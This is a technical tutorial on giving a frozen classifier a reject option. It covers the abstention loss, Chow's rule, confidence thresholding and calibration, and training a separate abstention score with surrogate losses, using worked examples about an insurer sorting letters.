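# Adding an abstention option to a trained classifier without retraining it

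## The reject option and the best rule for a fixed classifier

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter has two classes, while a program that names the bird in a photograph may have several hundred. Most classifiers are now made by machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts a model using examples with known classes. The trained model returns a class for every input, so the bird program names a bird even when the photograph is blurred or contains no bird.

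A *reject option*, also called abstention, lets the system decline to answer some of the time. The withheld cases usually go to a person or a more expensive test, and the remaining answers should be right more often. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons to decline. An input may be ambiguous, because the classes overlap in the data or because the model is too simple to follow the boundary between them. Collecting more data of the same sort does not remove this ambiguity. Or an input may be novel, meaning that it resembles none of the training examples.

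A reject option can be built in from the start by training a single model that has "decline" among its outputs, but this doesn't help someone who wants to keep a classifier they have already trained. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, point out that the original training has often taken hours or days, which makes repeating it just to add abstention impractical. Mohri, Andor and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor*, kept the model fixed for a different reason. Their task was to rewrite a sentence so that it makes sense outside its passage, and a sentence can have many acceptable rewrites. Training the rewriting model and the abstention decision together would mean checking every rewrite that any candidate model might produce, when the data contain only one correct version. Checking the output of one finished model is feasible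 because people can read a modest number of its rewrites and mark each as right or wrong.

Both cases lead to a two-stage scheme. The classifier stays unchanged, and a second function, fitted afterwards, selects which of the classifier's answers to accept.

### The abstention loss

The trained classifier h gives the answer h(x) to an input x, whose true class is y. A second function, r, assigns each input a number called the abstention score. The system gives the answer h(x) when r(x) is above zero and withholds it otherwise. The score may depend on anything computable from x, including the classifier's output.

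Comparing one abstention score with another takes a price list. In the notation of Mao and colleagues, the loss on a single case is

L(h, r, x, y) = 1[h(x) ≠ y] · 1[r(x) > 0] + c · 1[r(x) ≤ 0]

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A wrong answer that the system gives costs 1, a correct one costs nothing, and a withheld answer costs c, whether or not it would have been right. This is the abstention loss, and c is the abstention cost.

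The number c is the cost of a referral divided by the cost of an error, when correct automatic answers cost nothing. Suppose an insurer uses a classifier to sort incoming letters into claims and complaints. Correcting a misrouted letter costs 40 euros, and having a clerk read a letter costs 2 euros. Dividing both costs by 40 gives 1 for an error and c = 0.05 for a referral, so one error costs as much as 20 referrals. A single number is enough because dividing all costs by the same amount never changes which rule is cheapest. If a correct automatic answer costs K, a referral R and an error W, the same reasoning gives c = (R − K)/(W − K).

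In medicine, the cost of abstaining includes further tests and perhaps delayed treatment (Bartlett and Wegkamp, 2008, *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*). The cost can also vary with the input, if some letters take the clerk longer than others. However, c does not account for whether the clerk gets the letter right. Counting the clerk's errors turns the problem into deferral. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) treats abstention as the special case of deferral with one expert and a constant cost.

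Two more quantities describe a system's behaviour without any reference to prices. *Coverage* is the fraction of inputs on which the system gives an answer. *Selective risk* is the error rate among the answers it gives, and has no value if it gives none. They combine into the average abstention loss:

average loss = coverage × selective risk + c × (1 − coverage)

If a system answers 80% of its inputs and gets 5% of those wrong, its average loss is 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06 when each abstention has a loss of c = 0.1. Coverage and selective risk are not very informative on their own, because a system can lower its selective risk by answering only the easiest cases, or reach full coverage by never abstaining.

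### When to answer

The conditional error e(x) is the probability that the classifier's answer to an input x is wrong. It is a probability because the input may not determine the class. For example, two letters can be identical in everything the classifier measures and still belong on different desks.

If the system answers at input x, its loss is 1 with probability e(x) and 0 otherwise, so its expected loss is e(x). If it abstains, its loss is always c. Answering therefore has the lower expected loss when e(x) is below c, abstaining does when e(x) is above c, and the two are equal when e(x) = c. As long as r can take any value at any input, the decision at one input doesn't restrict the decision at another, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss at every input also minimizes the overall expected loss.

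The score r(x) = c − e(x) carries out this rule, as does any function with the same sign. The rule's average loss is the average of min(e(x), c). Always answering gives an average loss equal to the average of e(x), so the option to abstain lowers the average loss by the average of max(e(x) − c, 0). In *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, Soen (2025) proves the result as a theorem about a fixed model, using the same input-by-input minimisation. The proof holds even if the classifier is poor. In practice, r comes from a limited family of functions and cannot be set separately for each input, so the best score in that family may have a higher average loss than the ideal rule.

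The abstention cost c is thus also a limit on risk, which Bartlett and Wegkamp describe as the largest conditional probability of error that is still tolerable. The limit applies to each input. Under the best rule, every accepted input has a conditional probability of error below c, so the selective risk, which is the average of these probabilities, is also below c, sometimes much lower. If an insurer sets c = 0.05, for example, the best rule gives an error rate below 5% on the inputs it accepts.

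The rule keeps its form when no one can assign a loss c to a rejection, as can easily happen when errors and referrals have no common unit. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) consider two alternatives, maximizing coverage under a set limit on selective risk and minimizing selective risk at a set minimum coverage. They prove that, for any fixed classifier, an optimal solution to either problem accepts answers whose conditional risk is below some threshold and rejects those above it. Inputs exactly at the threshold may have to be accepted or rejected at random so that the system meets the set limit exactly. The threshold is c when that loss is known, and otherwise depends on how conditional risk is distributed over all the inputs.

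Some errors may be worse than others. Franc and colleagues define the conditional risk as the expected loss from the classifier's answer, and it replaces e(x). Suppose the insurer assigns a loss of 1 to overlooking a complaint and 0.1 to sending a claim to the complaints desk. With c = 0.05, the system should answer "complaint" even if that answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, because the expected loss is 0.03. It should withhold the answer "claim" at an 8% chance of being wrong, because the expected loss is 0.08.

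### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow began the formal study of the reject option with papers in 1957 and 1970. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), the 1957 paper covered both a fixed penalty per abstention and a cap on how often the system may abstain. Chow's problem was broader than the one above because he sought the best classifier and the best abstention rule together, given the true probability of every class at every input.

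The best classifier, called the Bayes classifier, predicts the most probable class at each input. Its chance of error there is 1 minus the highest class probability. Substituting this for e(x) gives Chow's rule, which answers with the most probable class if the chance of error is below c and abstains if it is above c. Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015), in *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option*, give the example of doctors who want a diagnosis only at 80% confidence and order further tests otherwise, which corresponds to c = 0.2.

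The rule does not need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with two classes and the same cost. Once a class is known to have a probability above 0.8, it does not matter whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The same is true for a fixed classifier, where it is enough to know whether the conditional error is above or below c.

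For a fixed classifier, e(x) is 1 minus the probability of the class that h predicts. The two rules agree when that class is the most probable one, but they can differ greatly when it isn't. Suppose that in the insurer's training data nearly every letter that opened with a policy number was a claim, and the classifier learned to treat the number as a sign of one. Customers have since begun to quote it in complaints. A letter now arrives that opens with a policy number, and the classifier labels it a claim, although the true probabilities are 0.97 for a complaint and 0.03 for a claim.

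Under Chow's rule with c = 0.05, the classifier should answer, because 1 − 0.97 is only 0.03. But that calculation applies only if the answer is "complaint". The frozen classifier's answer is wrong with probability 0.97, so giving it has an expected loss of 0.97, compared with 0.05 for withholding it. Chow's solution combines the test on the highest class probability with the ideal classifier, and the test is safe only with that classifier. (The literature uses the name loosely, and Soen also calls the rule for a fixed model "Chow's Rule".) The usual shortcut, thresholding the classifier's own confidence, adds another source of error, because that confidence is only an estimate of a class probability.

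No classifier can have a lower conditional error at x than one that predicts the most probable class. So, for the same c, wherever abstaining is strictly better under Chow's rule, it is also strictly better under the rule for a fixed classifier. The rule for a fixed classifier may also abstain on other inputs.

Fixing the classifier also changes which values of c make sense. With two classes, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 1/2, so the ideal classifier's conditional error is never above 1/2. For that classifier, abstaining can at best match answering when c = 1/2, and is always worse when c is higher, so Bartlett and Wegkamp restrict c to at most 1/2. For n classes, Ramaswamy and colleagues put the limit at (n − 1)/n, which is 0.9 for ten classes. With a fixed classifier, abstaining can help at any c below 1, because the conditional error can be as high as 1. For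 example, if c were 0.6, abstaining on the letter with the policy number would still reduce the expected loss by 0.37.

### Four kinds of letter

Suppose the insurer receives four kinds of letter, and all letters of the same kind have the same class probabilities and get the same answer from the classifier. The abstention cost is 0.05.

| Kind of letter | Share of post | Highest class probability | Does h name that class? | e(x) | Decision | Contribution to loss |
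|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed form | 60% | 0.99 | yes | 0.01 | answer | 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.0060 |
| Typed letter | 25% | 0.96 | yes | 0.04 | answer | 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.0100 |
| Handwritten letter | 10% | 0.70 | yes | 0.30 | withhold | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0050 |
| Opens with policy number | 5% | 0.97 | no | 0.97 | withhold | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 |

The average loss is 0.0235, or 94 cents a letter at the insurer's prices. Coverage is 85%. Wrong answers make up 0.016 of all letters, so selective risk is 0.016/0.85, about 1.9%.

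Without a reject option, the same classifier would have an error rate of 9.45% and cost 3.78 euros a letter, which is more than paying the clerk 2 euros a letter to read everything. More than half of those errors come from the 5% of letters that open with a policy number.

Applying Chow's test to this classifier's highest class probability would withhold the handwritten letters and answer the policy-number letters. Coverage would rise to 90%, selective risk to about 7.2%, and the cost to 2.78 euros a letter, still more than using the clerk alone. Chow's full solution, with the ideal classifier, would also answer 90% of the post, but at a selective risk of 1.9% and a cost of 90 cents a letter. In this example, keeping the flawed classifier adds 4 cents a letter, provided that the abstention score identifies the kind of letter it gets wrong.

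In the last row, reversing the classifier's answers would be better than withholding them, if the classifier can be modified. A two-class classifier that is wrong on 97% of some group of letters is right on 97% of them when its answers are reversed, so reversing has an expected loss of 0.03 per letter, compared with 0.05 for withholding. With more than two classes, knowing that an answer is probably wrong doesn't reveal the right one, and withholding may be the only option left.

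Changing the abstention cost moves the line between the letters:

| c | Letters answered | Coverage | Selective risk | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | printed forms | 60% | 1.0% | 0.0140 |
| 0.05 | printed and typed | 85% | 1.9% | 0.0235 |
| 0.40 | all but policy-number letters | 95% | 4.8% | 0.0660 |
| 0.60 | all but policy-number letters | 95% | 4.8% | 0.0760 |
| 0.98 | all | 100% | 9.5% | 0.0945 |

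As c increases, coverage grows and accuracy on the accepted cases falls, as Mohri and colleagues say to expect. Coverage moves in jumps because there are only four kinds of letter. The row for c = 0.60 is the one that an ideal two-class classifier could never produce, because abstaining still reduces the expected loss there even though c is above 1/2.

The insurer would not have the e(x) column in practice. A letter usually turns up only once, so the insurer can observe whether the classifier's answer was right or wrong, but not the underlying probability. Any practical method has to use such outcomes, or the classifier's own scores, to estimate whether e(x) is above or below c for each new input.

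## Thresholding the classifier's own confidence

A trained classifier usually produces numbers that can serve as a rough estimate of e(x), so the cheapest way to add abstention is to use them. A neural network computes one number per class, called a logit, and answers with the class that has the largest. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, zₙ into positive numbers that sum to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

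The standard measure of a classifier's confidence is the maximum softmax probability, the largest probability it assigns to any class. The system answers when this confidence s(x) is above a threshold t and abstains otherwise, which is equivalent to using the abstention score r(x) = s(x) − t. This method needs no second model, and it works on any system that attaches a probability to its answers, including language models.

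With true class probabilities, setting t = 1 − c would reproduce Chow's rule. Softmax outputs are only estimates, and confidence can be computed from them in more than one way. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives an example in which a classifier outputs (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) for one image and (0.55, 0.23, 0.22) for another, picking the first class both times. It is more confident about the first image if confidence is the maximum softmax probability, but more confident about the second if confidence is the gap between the top two classes, which is 0.21 for the first image and 0.32 for the second. The paper also compared three such scores on identical predictions, and each was best in at least one case.

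### Calibration and ranking

A confidence is calibrated if it matches the observed rate of correct answers. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write this as

Pr(Y = ŷ(X) | s(X) = t) = t for every t between 0 and 1

where ŷ(X) is the classifier's answer and Y the true class. Of all the inputs with confidence 0.90, for example, the classifier should get 90% right.

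A threshold can work perfectly well without this. Suppose a classifier has confidence 0.99 on inputs where it is right 95% of the time, 0.97 where it is right 90% of the time, and 0.90 where it is right 60% of the time. It is overconfident everywhere. With c = 0.08, the system should answer only the first group, but t = 1 − c = 0.92 would let the second group through as well. Setting t = 0.98 fixes the problem. To find that value, someone can try out thresholds on inputs with correctness labels, which record whether the classifier's answer was right, and keep the threshold with the lowest average abstention loss. (Choosing t so as to guarantee an error rate takes more care.)

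The threshold depends on how confidence orders the inputs. If inputs with a lower conditional error e(x) always have a higher confidence, then for every c there is a threshold that reproduces the best rule. For one particular c, it is enough that every input with e(x) below c has a higher confidence than every input with e(x) above c.

Calibration does not guarantee that confidence ranks inputs correctly by their chance of error, because it only concerns averages over all inputs with the same confidence. Suppose half of the insurer's letters come from customers and half from brokers, and the classifier has confidence 0.84 on all of them. It is wrong on 2% of the customers' letters and 30% of the brokers' letters. An error has a loss of 1, and an abstention has a loss of c = 0.10. A confidence threshold must treat all the letters alike, so the classifier either answers every letter, with an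 average loss of 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.16, or abstains on every letter, with a loss of 0.10. With a learned abstention score that can tell brokers from customers, it would answer the customers' letters and abstain on the brokers' letters, reducing the average loss to 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.06.

This classifier is overconfident, since its confidence is 0.90 but it is right on only 84% of the letters. Lowering its confidence to 0.84 would make it perfectly calibrated, but the threshold still couldn't separate the two kinds of letter. Calibration does help the insurer see that always abstaining is better than never abstaining, though both options are bad.

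The learned score helps only when c is between 0.02 and 0.30. Below that range both methods should withhold everything, and above it both should answer everything. The learned score's advantage is greatest at c = 0.16, where its loss is 0.09, compared with 0.16 for either threshold policy.

### A case where no threshold works

The letters all had the same confidence, which is an extreme case. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) gives an example in which the confidence varies but is still useless. There are two classes, +1 and −1, and the classifier computes a number h(x). The sign of h(x) is the answer, and its size, |h(x)|, is the confidence.

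For the ideal classifier, thresholding |h(x)| is equivalent to Chow's rule. If h(x) is the true probability of class +1 minus 1/2, the chance of error is 1/2 − |h(x)|. Chow's rule abstains when this chance exceeds c, so the threshold on |h(x)| should be 1/2 − c.

The argument can break down for real classifiers because they come from a limited family of functions. In the example, the input is a single number and the classifier is linear, so training can only choose where to cut the number line. *Boosting with Abstention*, by the same authors, redraws the same example with labelled points. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Below 2, the two classes are mixed half and half. Between 2 and 6 every input is in class +1, and above 6 every input is in class −1. The best cut is at 6, and the confidence is the distance from the cut.

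All of the errors are on inputs below 2, the region farthest from the cut. As the threshold rises, the system first withholds answers for inputs near 6, where the classifier is always right. With c = 0.10, answering everything gives an average loss of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and so does withholding everything. Every threshold in between gives a higher loss, up to 0.18. The separate abstention score r(x) = x − 2 withholds answers for exactly the mixed region below 2, which gives a loss of 0.02.

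Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) state more generally, in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention*, that abstaining on low confidence is suboptimal unless the classifier is the Bayes classifier. This condition must apply to the classifier's scores, not just its answers. The linear classifier in the example already gives a most probable class everywhere, since the classes are tied below 2, yet the threshold still fails. The condition is not strictly necessary, because a classifier with many wrong answers may still have low confidence in just those answers. The example proves that thresholds can fail badly, but a linear classifier on a line is a very rigid model, and experiments are needed to determine whether large neural networks fail in the same way.

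### How thresholds fare on image classifiers

The largest comparison is by Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Separate research communities had been proposing ways to detect a classifier's errors, each with its own tests, so Jaeger and colleagues compared the methods on the same tests. They used six main collections of images, including wildlife photographs, tissue slides and house numbers, and also tested on corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes and entirely new classes. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better.

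They concluded that none of the published methods beat the simple softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures. The main exception was images from entirely new classes, where methods using raw logits or distances between internal features often did better.

One of the losing methods, ConfidNet, is close to the two-stage scheme. It adds a network to the classifier and trains that network to estimate the probability that the classifier assigned to the true class. The table gives errors per 1,000 accepted images for convolutional networks, on test images of the same kind as the training images.

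| Images | Softmax, single run | ConfidNet | Softmax, average of 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife) | 62.3 | 143 | 52.6 |
| BREEDS (everyday objects and animals) | 8.19 | 8.30 | 7.79 |
| CAMELYON (tissue slides) | 10.1 | 5.04 | 6.93 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 70.2 | 72.7 | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 5.62 | 5.32 | 5.23 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 4.85 | 4.81 | 4.75 |

The method in the last column beats ConfidNet on five of the six collections, but the comparison is not fair when the classifier has to stay unchanged, because the method averages 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off, which changes the answers as well as the confidence. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed that ConfidNet was better at picking out errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The averaged softmax still had the lower AURC there because it made fewer errors.

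ConfidNet does better than a single run of softmax on three datasets and worse on three. The differences are small except for one large gain and one large loss. The gain is on the tissue slides, where results varied so much that the team did ten training runs instead of the usual five. This is weak support for using a learned score by default, though it doesn't show that learned scores are worse in general.

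Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding made many softmax baselines worse than they needed to be. When one logit is far above the others, the usual 32-bit precision rounds its softmax probability to exactly 1. The affected inputs are then tied and can't be ranked by confidence. For one highly accurate network on CIFAR-10, this happened on 82% of the images. Computing the softmax at 64-bit precision cut the AURC from 3.48 to 0.95 errors per 1,000 without changing the classifier.

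The softmax baseline has mostly held up in more recent work. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested the idea that an answer is unreliable if it changes when the image is slightly rotated, blurred or compressed. They measured how well a score separates right from wrong answers by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Over 201 evaluations, consistency did worse than the maximum softmax probability on clean images in every family of models. For frozen convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

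They explain that a small change to the image can flip the answer only if the gap between the top two logits is at most √2 times the distance the logits move. The softmax output already reflects this gap, so consistency can add information only if the logits move further for wrong answers than for right ones with the same gap, which they hardly do on clean images. Consistency did help in some cases where the confidence was misleading, such as on deliberately manipulated images.

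Softmax is a strong confidence score even for classifiers that were built to abstain. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) reports that models trained with their own selection mechanism can do better when a softmax threshold replaces that mechanism.

### Repairing the confidence

Some accurate classifiers have confidence scores that are nearly useless for abstention. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) examined 84 existing classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, one of the worst, the error rate on accepted images never fell below 5% at any threshold, and at low coverage, raising the threshold increased it.

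Their repair works on the logits and leaves the answers alone. It subtracts the mean logit μ, divides by a measure of the overall size of the logits, and takes the largest result as the confidence:

s(x) = maxₖ (zₖ − μ) / (Σⱼ |zⱼ − μ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The divisor differs from image to image, so the repair can change how the images rank by confidence. The one adjustable number, p, controls how much the largest logits dominate the divisor. Cattelan and Silva chose p using 5,000 labelled images and tested the result on another 45,000, repeating this over ten random splits. They reported a normalised AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, this score fell from 0.44 to 0.17, and the classifier could now reach a 2% error rate while answering 55% of the images.

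Of the 84 classifiers, 58 improved noticeably. For the other 26, the softmax was already as good as any alternative tested. On VGG16, an older and less accurate network, the repair made matters slightly worse (0.20 instead of 0.18), so the paper recommends comparing the two on labelled data and keeping the softmax if it does better. Fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to set p almost optimally. After the repair, a classifier's performance at abstention depended almost entirely on its accuracy.

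The classifiers that most needed repair tended to be underconfident rather than overconfident, spreading too much probability over implausible classes. Cattelan and Silva suspect that training techniques that deliberately soften the labels are responsible, but they did not establish the cause.

Calibration was a poor guide to what would help. The usual calibration method, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a constant T before the softmax. Choosing T to fit the class probabilities lowered EfficientNet-V2-XL only from 0.44 to 0.35, while choosing it to minimise the AURC lowered it to 0.20.

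That second figure seems to conflict with Rabanser and Papernot's view that temperature scaling has little effect on how inputs are ordered by confidence. They acknowledge that it can change the order, and give an example with three classes. An input with logits (−2, −3, −3) has confidence 0.576, and one with logits (0, −0.1, −3) has confidence 0.512. At T = 3 the confidences are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input now comes first. Such a swap is impossible with two classes. Rabanser and Papernot argue that swaps are rare because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. But once the temperature passes such a point, the inputs stay swapped unless their confidences cross again, so the argument doesn't show that few pairs swap. Their experiments do support their view for the networks they trained themselves, where temperature scaling improved calibration and left selective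 performance about the same. Most likely, there was little to repair in those networks and much more in some of the downloaded ones.

A repaired confidence is already a small second-stage model that takes the logits as input and has one fitted parameter. A larger learned score should therefore have to outperform the repaired confidence, because outperforming the raw softmax of a classifier with unreliable confidence is much weaker evidence that the larger model is useful.

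### When a learned score has room to help

Rabanser and Papernot compare a classifier that abstains with an ideal one that accepts all its correct answers before any of its wrong ones. They trace the shortfall to five sources: noise in the labels, the limits of the classifier, errors in the ranking, the finite amount of data, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and changes in the data. With the classifier frozen, a better abstention score can directly reduce only the ranking error, which is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs at a given coverage. For the letters from customers and brokers, accepting the better half would give 98% accuracy and accepting half at random gives 84%, so the ranking error at 50% coverage is 14 percentage points. Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores does not change this error.

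In one study, researchers trained image classifiers on 80% of the training data and used the rest to fit a small network that predicts the classifier's errors from its internal features, to see how much a second model could add. On CIFAR-10, the small network improved little on the classifier's own confidence. It gained considerably more on CIFAR-100, and more still on a dataset of 196 kinds of car. When the classifier was an ensemble of five networks, the small network added hardly anything on any of the three datasets.

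These gains are reductions in the squared error of the predicted error probability, which also improves when a second model only corrects overconfidence. Tuning the threshold would account for overconfidence without a second model. The gains also appeared with temperature-scaled confidence, so correcting overconfidence probably doesn't explain all of them, but they can't be interpreted directly as reductions in the abstention loss.

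Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, proved a related result for two classes. A second model can predict a classifier's loss better than the classifier's own estimate only if the classifier lacks *multicalibration*, which is calibration within many subgroups of the inputs as well as overall. For example, after recalibration to 0.84, the classifier is calibrated on the letters as a whole, but it is underconfident about customers and overconfident about brokers. A learned score can exploit this flaw. Retraining could in principle correct it, but if the classifier has to stay frozen, abstaining can limit the resulting errors.

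The same paper points to extra information as a promising case. For example, a hospital may use an X-ray classifier that someone else trained on images alone, while its own doctors have the patient's history. Even if the classifier makes the best possible use of the image, the history can help predict its errors.

A confidence score can also use the classifier's internal features, though the softmax already contains much of the same information. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured how far an image's features lie from those of correctly classified training images of the predicted class, after removing the main directions of variation. Making the distance specific to the predicted class raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used the distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with the softmax. The combined score matched or beat the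 softmax in 382 of 385 tests on altered or unusual images, across five networks. The gains were largest where the softmax was weak. For two versions of the same network, they were 0.42 points for the one with the poorer softmax and 0.08 for the other. Cattelan and Silva's repair can also improve a weak softmax, so it may provide some of this gain with less work.

To check whether a second model could help, the insurer can group letters with similar confidence by sender, length or date and compare the groups' error rates. If the rates hardly differ, or all fall on the same side of c, a second model would add little to a well-chosen threshold. If some are clearly above c and others clearly below, and the repaired confidence still doesn't separate those groups, a learned abstention score could save money, provided there are enough correctness labels to train it.

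## Training the abstention score with the classifier frozen

The insurer can train an abstention score in four steps:

1. Run the frozen classifier h on inputs with known classes, preferably from outside its training data.
2. Record a correctness label for each answer: right if h(x) = y, wrong otherwise.
3. Within some family of functions, such as small neural networks, find the r with the lowest average value of

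   1[h(x) ≠ y] · Φ(−r(x)) + c · Φ(r(x))

4. For a new input, give the answer h(x) if r(x) is above zero, and withhold it otherwise.

The loss in step 3, where Φ is a smooth decreasing function, comes from Mao and colleagues.

### What each term does

Step 3 can't minimise the abstention loss by gradient descent, which improves a model by making small changes that reduce the loss. The abstention loss depends only on the sign of r(x), so raising a score from 0.3 to 0.4, for example, doesn't change it. Mohri and colleagues note that minimising this loss is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

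The surrogate loss replaces the jumps with smooth curves. Φ(t) must be at least 1 whenever t is zero or negative, so that the surrogate is never below the abstention loss. Two common choices are the exponential, Φ(t) = exp(−t), and the logistic, Φ(t) = log₂(1 + exp(−t)).

With the exponential, the loss is exp(r(x)) + c · exp(−r(x)) on a wrong answer and c · exp(−r(x)) on a right one. The error term, exp(r(x)), penalises high scores on inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The withholding term, c · exp(−r(x)), penalises low scores on every input.

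The withholding term also applies to wrong answers, as in the abstention loss. Leaving it out for wrong answers would move the cut-off from e(x) = c to e(x) = c/(1 + c), or from 5% to about 4.8% for the insurer.

### The score that minimises the loss

At an input x, the classifier is wrong with probability e. The expected surrogate loss with the exponential Φ is

e · exp(r) + c · exp(−r)

Its derivative with respect to r is e · exp(r) − c · exp(−r), which is zero when exp(2r) = c/e. The best score is therefore

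r = ½ · ln(c/e)

For the logistic Φ, the derivative is proportional to e/(1 + exp(−r)) − c/(1 + exp(r)). Setting it to zero gives exp(r) = c/e, so the best score is r = ln(c/e), twice as large.

Both scores are positive when e is below c and negative when e is above c, so they give the same decisions as the best rule for a fixed classifier. With c = 0.05 and the exponential Φ, an input with e = 0.02 gets a score of ½ · ln(2.5), about +0.46, and the system answers. An input with e = 0.20 gets ½ · ln(0.25), about −0.69, and the system abstains.

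The training procedure doesn't need to be told e. Suppose the insurer has correctness labels for 10,000 letters, in the same proportions as before, and r can take a separate value for each kind of letter. The best score then depends only on two counts, the wrong answers and c times the number of letters:

| Kind of letter | Letters | Wrong answers | c × letters | Score, exponential Φ | Score, logistic Φ | Decision |
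|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed form | 6,000 | 60 | 300 | +0.80 | +1.61 | answer |
| Typed letter | 2,500 | 100 | 125 | +0.11 | +0.22 | answer |
| Handwritten letter | 1,000 | 300 | 50 | −0.90 | −1.79 | withhold |
| Opens with policy number | 500 | 485 | 25 | −1.48 | −2.97 | withhold |

In real data, the kinds of letter aren't marked out in advance, and r has to find them from whatever it reads.

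The same counting explains how training starts. Suppose another classifier makes exactly 500 errors in 10,000 cases, c is 0.05, and every score is zero, so that exp(r) and exp(−r) are both 1. The error terms add up to 500, and the withholding terms add up to 10,000 × 0.05 = 500. Raising every score by the same small amount increases one total as much as it reduces the other, so the best constant score is exactly zero. Always answering and always withholding would also be equally good, so training can improve on them only by giving different inputs different scores.

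With 300 errors, the best constant score would be +0.26, so the system would answer every input if the score had not learned to distinguish between inputs. With 800 errors, the best constant score would be −0.24, and the system would withhold every answer. Mao and colleagues set c near the lowest error rate they expected a classifier to reach, because this produces a reasonable number of abstentions. They used 0.03 for house numbers (SVHN), 0.05 for CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for CIFAR-100. That makes sense for an experiment, but the insurer's c comes from its prices, and even with the best score the system may abstain almost never or almost always.

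The choice of Φ matters more when some correctness labels are wrong. If a clerk marks a right answer as wrong on an input with an exponential score of 3, the mistake adds exp(3), about 20, to the total loss, as much as 20 real errors at a score of zero. The corresponding logistic score is 6, where the same mistake adds about 8.7. Mao and colleagues used the exponential in their experiments, but the logistic is probably safer when the labels are unreliable.

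### Why the error indicator has to be exact

The loss can include the factor 1[h(x) ≠ y], which jumps between 0 and 1, because the loss only has to be smooth in r. The classifier is frozen, so this factor is a fixed number for each labelled input.

Replacing the indicator with a smooth loss would do harm. The obvious choice is cross-entropy, which most classifiers minimise in training. It equals −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. With this loss, the best score would compare c with the expected cross-entropy instead of the chance of error.

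Suppose the classifier is right about every letter of some kind and gives the correct class a probability of p = 0.90 each time. The chance of error is zero, so the system should answer. But the cross-entropy is −ln 0.90, about 0.105, which is above c = 0.05. The score would be ½ · ln(0.05/0.105), about −0.37, and the system would withhold every answer. It would answer only if p were above 0.951.

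Mao and colleagues stress that their guarantees for the two-stage scheme depend on using the exact indicator. Joint training needs a smooth replacement because the classifier changes at every step, and they show that many natural replacements fail.

### The same task as weighted classification

Learning r amounts to sorting the classifier's answers into right and wrong, with different penalties for the two kinds of mistake. Mohri and colleagues show this by rewriting the abstention loss as the sum of three parts:

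- 1 − c for a wrong answer that the system gives
- c for a right answer that it withholds
- c for every wrong answer, given or withheld

The last part doesn't depend on r, so we can drop it. With c = 0.05, giving a wrong answer is 19 times as bad as withholding a right one.

The insurer could therefore use ordinary software for logistic regression, weighting the wrong answers by 0.95 and the right ones by 0.05. The best score under this loss is

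r = ln((1 − e)/e) − ln((1 − c)/c)

which is also zero at e = c. If r is flexible enough and there is plenty of data, this leads to the same decisions as the loss of Mao and colleagues.

Mohri and colleagues prefer their own surrogate, arguing that weighted classification lacked a comparable consistency bound. Weighted classification also did worse in their tests on two sets of small images, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). Since the ideal decisions are the same for both methods, the gap in performance must come from limited data, a restricted family of scores, or the optimisation. Any of these could differ in another application, so weighted logistic regression is still a sensible baseline.

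### A variant for a fixed text generator

For the sentence-rewriting task, Mohri and colleagues write the correctness label as a number a, which is +1 for an acceptable rewrite and −1 for an unacceptable one. Their surrogate loss is

exp(α(r − a)/2) + c · exp(−βr)

where α and β are positive constants. The label shifts the exponent instead of switching a term on and off. A wrong output multiplies the first term by exp(α/2) and a right one by exp(−α/2), so right outputs also push the score down a little. With α = 4, a wrong output counts about 55 times as much as a right one in this term.

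Because of that small push, the constants can't be chosen independently. Averaging over the label at an input with conditional error e gives an expected loss of

exp(αr/2) · I(e) + c · exp(−βr), where I(e) = e · exp(α/2) + (1 − e) · exp(−α/2)

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives the best score:

r = 2/(α + 2β) · ln(2βc / (α · I(e)))

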